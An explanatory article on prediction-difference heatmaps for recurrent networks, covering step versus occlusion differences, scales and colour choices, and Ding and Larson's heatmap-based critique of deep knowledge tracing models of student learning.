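# Prediction-difference heatmaps: explaining recurrent models by how their outputs change at each step

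## What does a recurrent model predict at each step?

A prediction-difference heatmap is a chart for inspecting a recurrent model, a kind of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Such a model can give a full list of predictions after every item. Subtracting each list from the next and colouring the differences by sign and size shows which predictions changed at each step. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, drew charts of this kind for a model that uses a student's answers so far to estimate how likely the student is to answer a question on each of many skills correctly. The same method works just as well on a hospital model that re-estimates a patient's risk every hour, or on a classifier that updates its prediction as it reads a film review. Whether the differences mean anything depends on what the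 model predicts at each step, which varies a good deal between models.

### The recurrent network

A sequence need not run in time. As Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) note in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, the steps may be equally spaced samples, such as the frames of a video, or they may have an order and no duration at all, like the words of a sentence. A standard network loses its whole internal state after each example. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and combines it with each new item. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, write the simplest version like this:

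h_t = g(U h_(t−1) + W x_t),  y_t = f(V h_t)

Here x_t is the item that arrives at step t, h_t is the hidden state after it, and y_t is the output vector, which holds the network's predictions at that step. U, W and V are matrices of weights that are learned in training and stay the same at every step. The function g is a fixed nonlinear function, and f usually turns raw scores into probabilities. The hidden state starts at zero, and each new state depends on the current item and the previous state, so h_t is a function of all the items from x_1 to x_t. These items are called the prefix at step t.

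Two neighbouring output vectors come from the same weights applied to two prefixes that differ by exactly one item. The approach depends on this property, which bidirectional networks lack. Jurafsky and Martin describe a bidirectional network as a pair of recurrent networks, one running from the start of the sequence and the other from the end. Both y_t and y_(t−1) then reflect the complete sequence, so subtracting them compares two positions in it and is a poor measure of the newest item's effect.

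Simple recurrent networks have trouble retaining distant information. In the textbook's example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", a network must retain the plural "flights" to predict "were", even though the singular "airline" is much closer. The hidden state has to serve the current prediction and also store whatever later predictions will need, and during training the error signal tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases both problems. It adds a second vector, the cell state, which carries information forward, and a set of gates, which are learned filters that control what the network erases from the cell state, what it writes there and how much passes into the hidden state. Ding and Larson's student model is an LSTM. The subtraction works the same way for an LSTM, which still gives one output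 vector per prefix.

How to interpret a change in the output depends on which function the output layer applies. If the possible answers exclude one another, the network applies a softmax, which makes the entries of the output vector sum to one. The entries of the difference between two output vectors must then sum to zero, so when one entry rises, at least one other must fall, and a class may lose probability simply because another class gained some. If several labels can hold at once, the network applies a separate sigmoid to each entry, which maps its score into the range from 0 to 1 independently of the other entries, so all the entries can rise together.

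### Three kinds of output

A model in intensive care might estimate, after every hour of readings, the probability that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its output means the same thing at hour 6 as at hour 5, but is based on one more hour of readings. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) studies models of this type, which at every step estimate the distribution of an outcome given all observations up to that step. Its simplest test case has three simulated signals with random spikes, and a label that switches from 0 to 1 as soon as a spike appears in one particular signal. Spikes in the other two don't affect the label. A network that has learned this rule should give a nearly flat output with one jump, which is easy to interpret. In the student model, too, each entry of the output vector refers to the same skill at every step,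 with one entry per skill (1,495 in the larger of Ding and Larson's two datasets).

However, whether a patient has sepsis now is a different question from whether they had it an hour ago. A rise in the estimate may mean that the patient got worse, or that the model received better evidence about a patient who was already ill. The difference between the two output vectors looks the same in both cases.

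Many classifiers give their answer once, at the end. Jurafsky and Martin explain that to decide whether a film review is positive, the network reads it word by word, and a final layer turns the last hidden state into a prediction. The earlier steps need no output, so training attaches no loss (the penalty it tries to reduce) to them. In *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) apply the final layer to earlier hidden states as well. They call the result the expected prediction, which is the output the model would give if the current word were the last. They tried this on two LSTMs, one that classified film reviews with 85% accuracy and one that sorted Reuters articles into five classes with 93% accuracy. For one article, the five classes stay indistinguishable until step 15, and the values hardly change after step 20. In one film review,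 the expected prediction moves sharply towards "positive" at an actress's name. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, since nothing in the text up to that point praises the film.

Training never penalised this network for what its final layer would output in the middle of a review. The hidden state at word 5 only has to be useful to later steps, and it may hold information in a form that the final layer doesn't decode correctly. A swing in the output between words 5 and 6 could be a revised prediction or an intermediate stage in a computation that training didn't require to make sense at that point.

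A training method from medicine narrows the gap. Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit, each a record of 13 measurements such as heart rate and blood glucose, and trained LSTMs to assign 128 possible diagnoses. Their simplest network gives an output only at the last step. In the variant they call target replication, they copy the final diagnoses to every step as the correct answer there too, and they train on a weighted mix:

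α × (average loss over all steps) + (1 − α) × (loss at the last step), with α between 0 and 1

Target replication was intended to make training easier, and the networks trained with it did perform better, although diagnosis still used only the last output. It also turns an end-of-sequence classifier into a model that predicts the same target at every step, which makes the differences between its outputs much safer to interpret.

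The clinical records in the same study had gaps, and the researchers filled some of them backwards, with values from later readings. They consider this acceptable for classifying whole episodes but not for forecasting. The prefix up to hour 5 can then contain a value that a nurse recorded at hour 8, and a heatmap would show the resulting change in the prediction three hours too early.

A language model predicts the next word. After "Thanks for all the", its output vector holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary, including "fish". One step earlier, after "Thanks for all", it also held a probability for "fish", but as the fourth word of the sentence rather than the fifth. The probability of "fish" will probably rise a lot between the two steps, but the rise is not a revised estimate, because the two outputs predict different positions in the sentence. Part-of-speech tagging, in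 which the network labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, has the same problem, because every output concerns a different word. The difference between successive outputs has an obvious meaning when they all predict the same thing and the network was trained to predict it at every step. Otherwise, the reader has to interpret the difference and justify that interpretation.

### Why the change matters

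*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that monitor patients and other processes as data arrive, gives a clear example of why changes in predictions matter. In it, a model puts a patient's probability of sepsis at 50%. If the previous prediction was 90%, the patient is improving. If it was 10%, the patient may be deteriorating badly. The current prediction is 50% in both cases, so a method that explains only that prediction can't distinguish them, but the change is −40 points in the first case and +40 in the second.

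Kim and colleagues also describe a three-step scenario in which the risk rises from 10% to 90%, then falls to 70%. A clinician at the third step wants to know what lowered the risk by 20 points. Kim and colleagues argue that a standard explanation of the 70% will instead highlight the readings that raised the risk at the second step, because those readings are why it is still high. They present the scenario as an illustration, not as the output of a real explanation method. It shows that explaining the current risk is different from explaining the change in risk, but not how often existing methods give doctors the wrong explanation.

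Changes alone are also incomplete, because they omit the level of the prediction, which in medicine often decides the treatment. A rise from 10% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 90% are both +40 points, but a hospital would be unlikely to respond to them in the same way.

### Two meanings of "prediction difference"

The phrase "prediction difference" is older than these heatmaps and began with another meaning. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced a method called prediction difference analysis in 2008, for classifiers that take a fixed set of input features. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, later adapted it to images. The idea is to compare the prediction when a feature is known with the prediction when it is unknown. The hard part is "unknown", since few classifiers accept a blank. The 2008 paper proposed marking the value as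 missing, retraining the classifier without the feature, or averaging the prediction over the values the feature might have taken. Retraining a large image network for every feature is out of the question, so Zintgraf and colleagues average. They remove one small square patch at a time, fill the hole with samples that fit the surrounding pixels, and average the class probabilities that result. They then compute

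log2 odds(with the patch) − log2 odds(without it), where odds = p/(1 − p)

If removing a patch lowers the probability of a class from 90% to 50%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the patch scores about 3.2. A positive score means the patch is evidence for the class, while a negative score means that removing it raises the class's probability. In a picture that the network correctly labels "cockatoo", the bird's face scores as evidence for the label and parts of its body as evidence against it. The researchers suspect that the network treats the body as evidence for its second most likely class, "white wolf". The score also depends on how the removed patch is filled in. A patch that is easy to predict from the neighbouring pixels scores low even when it is relevant to the class, because the samples that replace it restore most of the removed information.

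"Occlusion difference" is a good name for this quantity, after an earlier experiment in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus occluded parts of an image with a grey patch and watched the class probability. The subtraction behind the heatmaps is a step difference. Writing F for the network's output on whatever sequence it has read, and T for the length of the whole sequence:

- step difference: F(x_1 … x_t) − F(x_1 … x_(t−1))
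- occlusion difference for item i: F(x_1 … x_T) − F(x_1 … x_T with x_i removed or replaced)

The step difference is the change in output when the next input is added to a prefix, before any later input arrives. The occlusion difference is the change when one input is removed from the complete sequence and all the others, including later ones, stay in place. The two agree for the last item if removing it means cutting it off, but they can differ even there if the analyst replaces it with a typical value. For earlier items, they can differ greatly. A classifier's output may hardly change when the word "not" arrives in a review, although deleting "not" from the finished phrase "not good" would reverse the prediction.

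The two kinds of picture are easy to confuse because both use the label "prediction difference" and similar colours. Zintgraf and colleagues colour evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue, while Ding and Larson use warm colours for predictions that rose and cold colours for predictions that fell. Tonekaboni and colleagues use both quantities in one study but keep them separate. Their own score starts from the shift between the model's predictions at successive steps, and they compare it with other methods, including "feature occlusion", which replaces a feature with a random value.

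### Attribution and faithfulness

An occlusion difference is an attribution, which is a number meant to measure how much an input contributed to a prediction or to a change in one. A step difference measures only how much an output changed from one step to the next. For example, the estimate for some skill might rise by 0.1 at step 9. The difference becomes an attribution when someone credits that rise to the student's answer at step 9, which can be wrong even if the difference was calculated correctly.

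Getting such claims right is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on evaluating explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

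Readers can make the same mistake with heatmaps of changes. If a patient's estimated risk jumps at the hour when blood pressure falls, a doctor will find the chart convincing whether the network responded to the blood pressure or to something else in that hour's readings. Studying the chart more closely won't settle the matter. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge by eye whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

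They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always depart from the model on some input, and a critic can expect to find such a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. By that standard, a method for explaining changes in risk could be faithful enough for one hospital's sepsis model, or for patients whose readings arrive every hour, but not for patients whose readings are mostly missing.

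## How is a prediction-difference heatmap made and read?

Making the heatmap takes one run of a trained network over one sequence. The analyst feeds in the items x_1 to x_T in order, stores the output vector after each of them, and subtracts each stored vector from the next. The cell for step t and output k holds

d_(t,k) = y_(t,k) − y_(t−1,k)

The analyst colours these numbers on a scale that is neutral at zero, usually with warm colours for rises and cool colours for falls. The analyst then marks each input beside its row, because a row of changes is hard to interpret without knowing which input came just before it. In Ding and Larson's charts, the steps run from bottom to top and the skills from left to right, with correct answers in blue and incorrect ones in orange.

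Mislabeled rows, dropout and padding can all introduce errors into the chart. Student models of this kind are called deep knowledge tracing (DKT) models. Their output after answer t predicts answer t+1, so it is easy to label row t with answer t+1 by mistake. The correct label is answer t, the latest one the network has read. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, has to be off, or two runs over the same prefix will give different outputs, adding noise to the chart. When a network processes several sequences together, the software usually pads the shorter ones with blanks, and the rows for those blanks should be removed.

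### An example with three skills

An invented model is small enough to work through by hand. It tracks three skills, A, B and C, and keeps one logit for each. A logit is the score that the sigmoid turns into a probability p, and it equals log(p/(1 − p)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of .5. All three logits start at 0. At each step, every logit first shrinks to 0.8 of its value, and then the student's answer adds something:

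- a correct answer on A adds 1.0 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C
- a correct answer on B adds 0.2 to A, 1.0 to B and 0.2 to C

The student answers questions on skills A, A and B, all correctly. After the first answer, the logits are (1.0, 0.4, 0.2). After the second, A's logit is 0.8 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.8. After the third, it is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 = 1.64. The same arithmetic gives the logits for the other two skills.

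| Step | Answer | Logits (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Step difference (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 0, 0, 0 | .500, .500, .500 | none |
| 1 | A, correct | 1.000, 0.400, 0.200 | .731, .599, .550 | +.231, +.099, +.050 |
| 2 | A, correct | 1.800, 0.720, 0.360 | .858, .673, .589 | +.127, +.074, +.039 |
| 3 | B, correct | 1.640, 1.576, 0.488 | .838, .829, .620 | −.021, +.156, +.031 |

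Colouring the values in the last column produces the heatmap. The analyst should subtract before rounding, because the rounded probabilities for A at steps 2 and 3 differ by .020, while the true difference is closer to .021.

### Rows, columns and blocks

Each row shows how the predictions changed when one input arrived. In row 3, the student answers a question on B correctly, and the estimates for B and C rise. The estimate for A falls by .021 because the shrinkage reduced A's logit by more than the answer increased it. A correct answer can therefore lower a prediction, even in a model whose rules for correct answers only increase logits.

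Each column shows how one output changes from step to step. The student never answers a question on C, yet the values in C's column are +.050, +.039 and +.031. These cells get paler while the estimate keeps rising, because a pale cell means a small change, not a low probability. A skill with a white cell could have an estimate of .05 or .95. The cells in a column add up to the overall change in that output, which for A is the rise from .500 to .838.

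A block is a group of neighbouring columns that keep the same colour over several rows. In the example, all three skills rise together in rows 1 and 2, but A no longer changes with the other two in row 3. In a model with hundreds of skills, a row that is warm across its whole width means that nearly every estimate rose at once. A warm patch covering only six fraction skills over ten steps suggests that the network treats those skills as related. One student's chart isn't enough to confirm this, because the six skills may have risen together only because of the questions that student got.

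Other researchers plot the predictions themselves. *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (Yeung and Yeung, 2018) has a heatmap in which darker cells mean higher probabilities. *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has one that covers 14 skills on a scale from red to green, with the student's true results printed in the cells as ones and zeros. On such a chart, A and B would have almost the same colour after step 3 (.838 and .829), although B had just risen sharply and A had slipped. The difference heatmap shows these changes but not the probabilities themselves, so it makes sense to put the two charts side by side.

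### The first row

Row 1 has no earlier row to subtract, so the example subtracted the model's starting output, .500 for every skill. Ding and Larson instead filled the bottom row of their charts with the raw first output, so that row shows levels while the rows above it show changes. In the example, that row would hold (.731, .599, .550), which a reader could mistake for three large rises. Stretching the colour range to fit .731 would also limit B's jump of .156 to about a fifth of the warm colours.

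Subtracting the starting output keeps the rows consistent, but that output may not mean much. Yeung and Yeung note that the hidden state of a DKT network usually starts as zeros or random numbers. If it starts as random numbers, row 1 is partly random too. Even if it starts as zeros, training never compares the starting output with an answer, because the loss begins by comparing y_1 with the student's second answer. It is often safest to leave row 1 out, in which case each column adds up to the change since step 1.

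### Probability or logit

The size of a change depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits. Adding 1 to a logit moves a probability of .50 to .73, but it moves .95 only to .98. A heatmap of probability changes therefore gets paler as the predictions approach 0 or 1, even if each new input shifts the logits as much as before. In logits, the third row of the example is (−.160, +.856, +.128), so A's fall is larger than C's rise, whereas in probabilities it was smaller.

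Logits have an attractive interpretation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which proposes explanations based on a quantity called the weight of evidence, writes Bayes' rule as a sum:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a network's predictions followed Bayes' rule for one fixed hypothesis, the change in a logit would be exactly the weight of the newest input, given everything before it. Training doesn't guarantee this, and it isn't true of the invented model, whose logits shrink at every step whatever the student answers.

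*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* also cites psychological research in which people's stated confidence was proportional to log odds, which would make logits natural units for a reader. I'm less sure this applies to a clinician who starts a treatment at a risk of 20%, because that decision depends on the probability. Logits also magnify changes near certainty. A move from .998 to .999, which few hospitals would care about, is +0.69 in logits, the same as a move from .50 to .67.

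Rounding can also turn a probability into exactly 0 or 1, which has an infinite logit. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by replacing p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. With 10,000 examples and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 10,001/10,002, which has a logit of about 9.2. An analyst who can read the logits from the network, before the sigmoid, doesn't need this correction.

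With a softmax, adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a whole row of raw-score differences can be warm even though no prediction changed. Computing log(p/(1 − p)) for each class avoids this problem. Zintgraf and colleagues compared raw scores with probabilities in their image method, using a photograph for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The raw-score pictures for the three classes looked alike, since the same features support every kind of elephant, while the probability pictures differed and showed that the ears decided between the classes. A heatmap of step differences can likewise show either the support for a class, using raw scores, or its lead over its rivals, using probabilities.

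The chart should state its scale, because a difference of .2 is a tenth of the range from −1 to 1 but a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. Ding and Larson call their outputs probabilities, which would run from 0 to 1, but they also write that a student who had mastered nothing would ideally get an output of all minus ones.

### Colour

For data centred on zero, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, recommend a diverging scale, in which two contrasting colours meet in the middle. According to the guide *Colormap Normalization*, the widely used Python plotting library Matplotlib by default spreads the colours evenly between a minimum and a maximum, normally the smallest and largest values in the data. In the example these are −.021 and +.231, so the neutral colour would fall at +.105 and five of the eight rises would appear in cold colours. Matplotlib's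 centred option makes zero neutral by setting the range from −.231 to +.231. Another option gives each side of zero its own range, but this would make A's fall of .021 as dark as its rise of .231.

Standard heatmap functions in the statistical language R can be more misleading. *A tutorial in displaying mass spectrometry-based proteomic data using heat maps* (Key, 2012) explains that they usually rescale each row to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helps when only the pattern within a row matters. In row 2 of the example, the mean change is +.080, so B (+.074) and C (+.039) would appear in cold colors even though both rose. Rescaling would also make a step with almost no change look as dramatic as any other.

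Outliers leave fewer colours for the other values. Key generated 1,000 values around 6 and another 20 around 15, then divided the full range into 15 equal colour bins. Five bins were empty, four held the 20 outliers, and the remaining six held the other 1,000 values. She suggests putting the most extreme values, such as the top and bottom 1%, in separate bins and spacing the rest evenly. For step differences, the two cut-offs should be equally far from zero, and the legend should state them. Charts comparing two students or two models need the same colour mapping, a use Gu (2022) describes in *Complex heatmap visualization*.

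The choice of colours also affects how accurately people read the heatmap. Crameri and colleagues estimate that 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, and many of these readers could not tell a rise from a fall on a red–green chart. They also find that a rainbow scale can misrepresent values by more than 7% of the displayed range. On a range of ±.231, that is an error of about .032, more than A's entire fall. Key prefers blue for low values, white for the middle and red for high ones, which suits step differences.

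### Order and selection of outputs

Unlike steps, outputs often have no natural order, and blocks appear only if related outputs are neighbours. *MHeatmap* (2026), which proposes a way to reorder rectangular tables, notes that a good order can turn a scattered view into blocks or bands. Its method takes non-negative entries, so an analyst would have to discard the signs of the differences to use it. The more common approach is hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar columns or groups of columns. Heatmap functions often reorder both axes by default, so the analyst has to turn off reordering for the steps.

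The column order depends on how similarity is measured. In the example, correlation places C beside A because both columns decline from step to step, with a correlation of .99. Euclidean distance, which compares the actual values, places C beside B (a distance of .14, against .21 to A). Three steps are far too few to draw conclusions from, but longer sequences have the same ambiguity. Key describes another version of correlation distance that ignores the sign, which would place outputs that always move in opposite directions next to each other. An order taken from the curriculum or from other students' sequences is better for testing whether a group of skills really moves together, because the analyst hasn't arranged the columns to make blocks appear in this chart.

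Large models have more outputs than a page can hold. Ding and Larson show only the first 100 skills for their larger dataset, about 7% of the total. Drawing every output doesn't fully solve this because, as Gu points out, several cells share one pixel when a matrix has more columns than the screen has pixels. If the software averages them, a rise of .1 and a fall of .1 cancel out and appear white. Showing only the outputs that changed most is reasonable for finding interesting steps, but it makes the model look more volatile than it is.

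### One number per row

With a long sequence, it helps to compute the overall size of each row before looking at individual cells. Three measures are common:

- L1 size: the sum of the absolute differences, Σ_k |d_(t,k)|
- Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of squared differences, √(Σ_k d_(t,k)²)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ_k y_(t,k) log(y_(t,k)/y_(t−1,k)), for outputs that form one probability distribution

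A model with separate sigmoids has one two-way distribution per output. If an output moves from q to p, its divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), and adding these up gives a total for the row, which treats the outputs as independent. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

| Step | L1 size | Euclidean distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .380 | .256 | .136 |
| 2 | .240 | .152 | .062 |
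| 3 | .207 | .160 | .066 |

The measures rank steps 2 and 3 differently. L1 size is larger at step 2, where all three estimates rose moderately. Euclidean distance is larger at step 3, because squaring gives extra weight to B's jump there. The divergence is also larger at step 3. All three measures discard the signs, so a row of rises and a row of falls can get the same score.

KL divergence is more sensitive to changes near certainty. A change of .04 scores .003 when the prediction moves from .50 to .54, but .025 when it moves from .95 to .99. The score also depends on direction, so moving back from .99 to .95 scores .041. Tonekaboni and colleagues measure the shift at each step as the divergence of the current prediction from the previous one, and chose this direction so that the current prediction supplies the weights. The score becomes infinite if the previous output gave zero probability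 to an outcome that now has a positive probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both outputs with their average.

In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tried L1 size, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence in their own method and chose L1 size based on its performance. Their method compares predictions with and without a feature's recent values, so the result is only weak evidence about which measure is best for comparing successive outputs.

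L1 size grows with the number of outputs, so comparing models requires an average. Yeung and Yeung divide by the number of skills and steps. For an ordinary DKT network on a dataset with 124 skills, they report an average absolute change of .083 per prediction and step, and a root mean square of .128. These would be equal if every cell changed by the same amount, so the changes must be quite uneven. Yeung and Yeung also define a check that keeps the sign. It covers only the skill the student has just answered. Each step from step 2 onwards scores +1 if the prediction moved in the direction of the answer and −1 if it moved the other way, and the scores are averaged. The invented model scores a perfect 1 because the check leaves out A's fall at step 3.

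### Practical strengths

The heatmap takes little computation because the network produces all the outputs in a single pass, and only subtraction remains. By contrast, Zintgraf and colleagues' method took an average of 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image on the three networks they tested. Tonekaboni and colleagues' method requires training a second network to generate plausible values for unobserved features, then running the original model on many samples from it.

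Plain subtraction also needs no invented inputs, because every prefix used for the heatmap is the beginning of a real record. The differences therefore measure exactly how the outputs changed, with no sampling error and no dependence on a filler value. An occlusion difference, by contrast, can require a sequence unlike anything in the training data.

One pass covers every output, while gradient-based methods usually need a separate backward pass for each one. The analyst doesn't need the network's weights, as long as the system reports its full predictions after each step. In a hospital, each new row would be available as soon as the next reading arrived.

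## What did the heatmaps show about models of student knowledge?

Tutoring software needs to estimate what each student already knows in order to choose their next exercise. Knowledge tracing is the task of making that estimate from the student's answers so far. For each answer, a model usually receives the skill that the question required and whether the student got it right. Researchers can't observe knowledge directly, so they judge the model by how well it predicts the student's next answer.

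Ding and Larson first criticized DKT in *Why Deep Knowledge Tracing Has Less Depth than Anticipated* (2019), and their 2021 paper extends the criticism to a much larger dataset. They concluded that DKT probably estimates a student's general ability rather than tracking separate skills. They got this idea from their heatmaps and then ran several experiments to test it.

### One model per skill

The older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), keeps skills apart by design. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, explain that BKT sorts a student's answers by skill and uses a separate model for each one. Within a model, the student either has or hasn't mastered the skill, and four probabilities determine the predictions:

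- the probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first exercise
- the probability of learning it between one exercise and the next
- the probability of guessing correctly without having mastered it
- the probability of slipping, which means answering incorrectly despite having mastered it

Suppose these are .40, .10, .20 and .10. Before any answer, the predicted probability of a correct answer is .40 × .90 + .60 × .20 = .48. If the student then answers correctly, Bayes' rule raises the probability of mastery from .40 to .36/.48 = .75. The chance of learning adds a tenth of the remaining .25, which gives .775, and the predicted probability of another correct answer is about .74.

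A heatmap of BKT would have only one coloured cell in each row, for the skill the student practised at that step. After a correct answer, that cell would always be warm, provided that students who have mastered a skill answer correctly more often than students who guess. After an incorrect answer, it would usually be cold. For example, if the initial probability of mastery is .05, an incorrect answer lowers it below .01, but the chance of learning then raises it to .11, so the predicted probability of a correct answer rises from .235 to .274 and the cell is warm.

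*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) notes that tutoring systems still use BKT in production and that its parameters have direct educational meanings. BKT's main weakness is that a student's answers about fractions don't affect its predictions about decimals.

### One network for all skills

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (DKT; Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate models with a single recurrent network. With M skills, each input is a vector of 2M entries, all 0 except for a single 1, whose position encodes both the skill and whether the student answered correctly. Khajah and colleagues estimate that a DKT network with 50 skills and 200 hidden units has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 200 for 50 BKT models.

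The usual score for such models is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ASSISTments, a set of records from an online mathematics tutor, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of .86 for DKT, compared with .67 for BKT and .69 for the best earlier result. On records from the teaching site Khan Academy, DKT scored .85 and BKT scored .68.

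They also presented DKT as easy to interpret. One of their charts follows a student through 50 Khan Academy exercises and plots DKT's predictions of how she would do on six types of exercise. Judging by these predictions, she masters finding the x- and y-intercepts of a line and then has trouble applying this to graphs of linear equations. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) is less optimistic, because the hidden state doesn't explicitly show how well the student has mastered anything.

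After each answer, the network outputs a prediction for every skill, but the training loss depends only on the prediction for the skill that comes up next. In a network with 1,495 skills, the other 1,494 predictions don't affect the loss at that step. A heatmap therefore consists mostly of changes in predictions that were not compared with a student's answer at the time.

### Two students

Ding and Larson drew one heatmap for a student who gave 23 answers in ASSISTments, using a version of the 2009–10 records from which other researchers had removed duplicates. Their second heatmap covers 18 answers by a student in EdNet, a dataset with millions of interactions. EdNet labels its questions with 188 tags, and Ding and Larson treated each combination of tags as a separate skill, which gave them 1,495 skills.

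In both heatmaps, most predictions rise after a correct answer and fall after an incorrect one. Ding and Larson consider this reasonable, since many skills are related. Yeung and Yeung had noticed the same thing in their own charts of predictions for a student, but considered it a fault. In their view, a wrong answer on one skill doesn't mean the student has become worse at the others. However, a prediction can fall even if the student has lost no knowledge, because a wrong answer is also evidence about what the student knew before answering.

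The ASSISTments student answers questions on skill 113 correctly from step 14 to step 19, and over these steps the output changes less and less until it is nearly constant. Changes in probability shrink near 1 anyway, so the chart alone can't show whether the network has stopped responding to further correct answers.

Step 9 is the strangest, because the predictions fall even though the student answers correctly. The student has just moved from skill 120 to skill 113, and Ding and Larson find it curious that a change of skill would lower the predictions after a correct answer. They write that such falls occur in datasets of different sizes, but don't say how often.

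It can make sense for the prediction for one skill to fall after an exercise on another. Khajah and colleagues describe a version of BKT with forgetting, in which a student may forget a skill during each exercise on a different one, whether or not they answer it correctly. In the invented model with three skills, A's estimate fell after a correct answer on B because every step shrank the logits. Switching skills may also be informative. According to Khajah and colleagues, students in ASSISTments practise one skill at a time and then move on, so a network could learn that students do worse just after starting a new skill. One heatmap isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

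A fall in the prediction for a skill is harder to defend when the student has just answered a question on that skill correctly. Yeung and Yeung measured how often predictions fall after a correct answer or rise after an incorrect one, scoring each change +1 if it goes in the expected direction and −1 if it goes the other way. An ordinary DKT network averages .30 on the 2009 ASSISTments data, so about 35% of the changes went the wrong way. Not all of these changes are errors, because a rise after an incorrect answer can be legitimate, as the BKT example shows, but 35% is still a lot.

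### A student who is always right

Ding and Larson tested whether the network really converges during a run of correct answers by simulating a student who answers 100 questions on the same skill, all correctly. They repeated this with three randomly chosen skills, numbers 7, 8 and 24. At every step they recorded the network's activations, a long vector of the LSTM's gates, cell state and hidden state.

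Ding and Larson examined the activations in two ways. They first plotted them using t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points on a page and tries to keep similar vectors close together. The three sequences started in different places and ended close to each other. They also measured the Euclidean distance between the activations at successive steps, which became increasingly small after about 20 steps. The distances between the activations for the three skills also became extremely small. They write that other skills behaved the same way, and that a student who always answers incorrectly ends in a similar common state at the other extreme.

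These measurements add to the heatmap's evidence, because the activations don't have to settle when probabilities approach 1. They are also the strongest evidence that DKT ignores which skill the student has practised. A recurrent network normally settles when it keeps receiving the same input, but the inputs differed between the three students, so a network that kept a separate record for each skill should have ended in three different states.

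The evidence from the predictions is weaker. After 20 correct answers, most skills have a predicted probability above .5, whichever skill the student practised. But students get most questions right in general. *Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) reports that 64.54% of the answers in a cleaned version of the ASSISTments data were correct. A model that ignored the student and predicted each skill's average would also put many skills above .5.

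The imaginary student is also unlike real students. A run of 100 correct answers on one skill must be rare in a system where students move on to new skills, so training does little to make the network preserve the skill's identity over such a run. The hidden units may simply reach the limits of their range. The experiment shows how the network responds to an extreme input, and it may respond differently when a real student answers a dozen questions on three skills with some mistakes.

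Ding and Larson also compared the network's activations after just one answer from each of many students. On the t-SNE plot, correct and incorrect answers formed two clusters, but the answers didn't cluster by skill within them. They acknowledge that one step may be too early for skill clusters to appear. The network may also encode the skill in a way the plot doesn't show, because two dimensions can't capture everything in a vector with hundreds of entries.

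### The same answers in another order

The next experiment tested whether DKT's predictions depend on what the student did on other skills just before. Ding and Larson give two example sequences with the same answers to questions on skills 6, 9 and 24. In the first, the first question on skill 24 comes after three wrong answers on skill 9, while in the second it comes after three right answers on skill 6. The order of answers within each skill is the same in both, so BKT learns the same model from them. They expect DKT to give a lower prediction for skill 24 in the first sequence, because recent inputs have more influence on a recurrent network.

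They then rearranged whole datasets, keeping the answers on each skill in order but spreading them out among answers on other skills. The table gives the resulting AUC, along with the results of their next experiment, which used an untrained network. PFA, or performance factors analysis, is a simple method that predicts an answer from counts of the student's earlier successes and failures on the skill.

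| Dataset | BKT | PFA | DKT | DKT, reordered data | DKT, recurrent layer untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 09–10 (a) | .60 | .70 | .81 | .72 | .79 |
| ASSISTments 09–10 (b) | .63 | .73 | .82 | .72 | .79 |
| ASSISTments 09–10 (c) | .63 | .73 | .75 | .71 | .73 |
| ASSISTments 14–15 | .64 | .69 | .70 | .67 | .68 |
| KDD | .62 | .71 | .79 | .76 | .76 |
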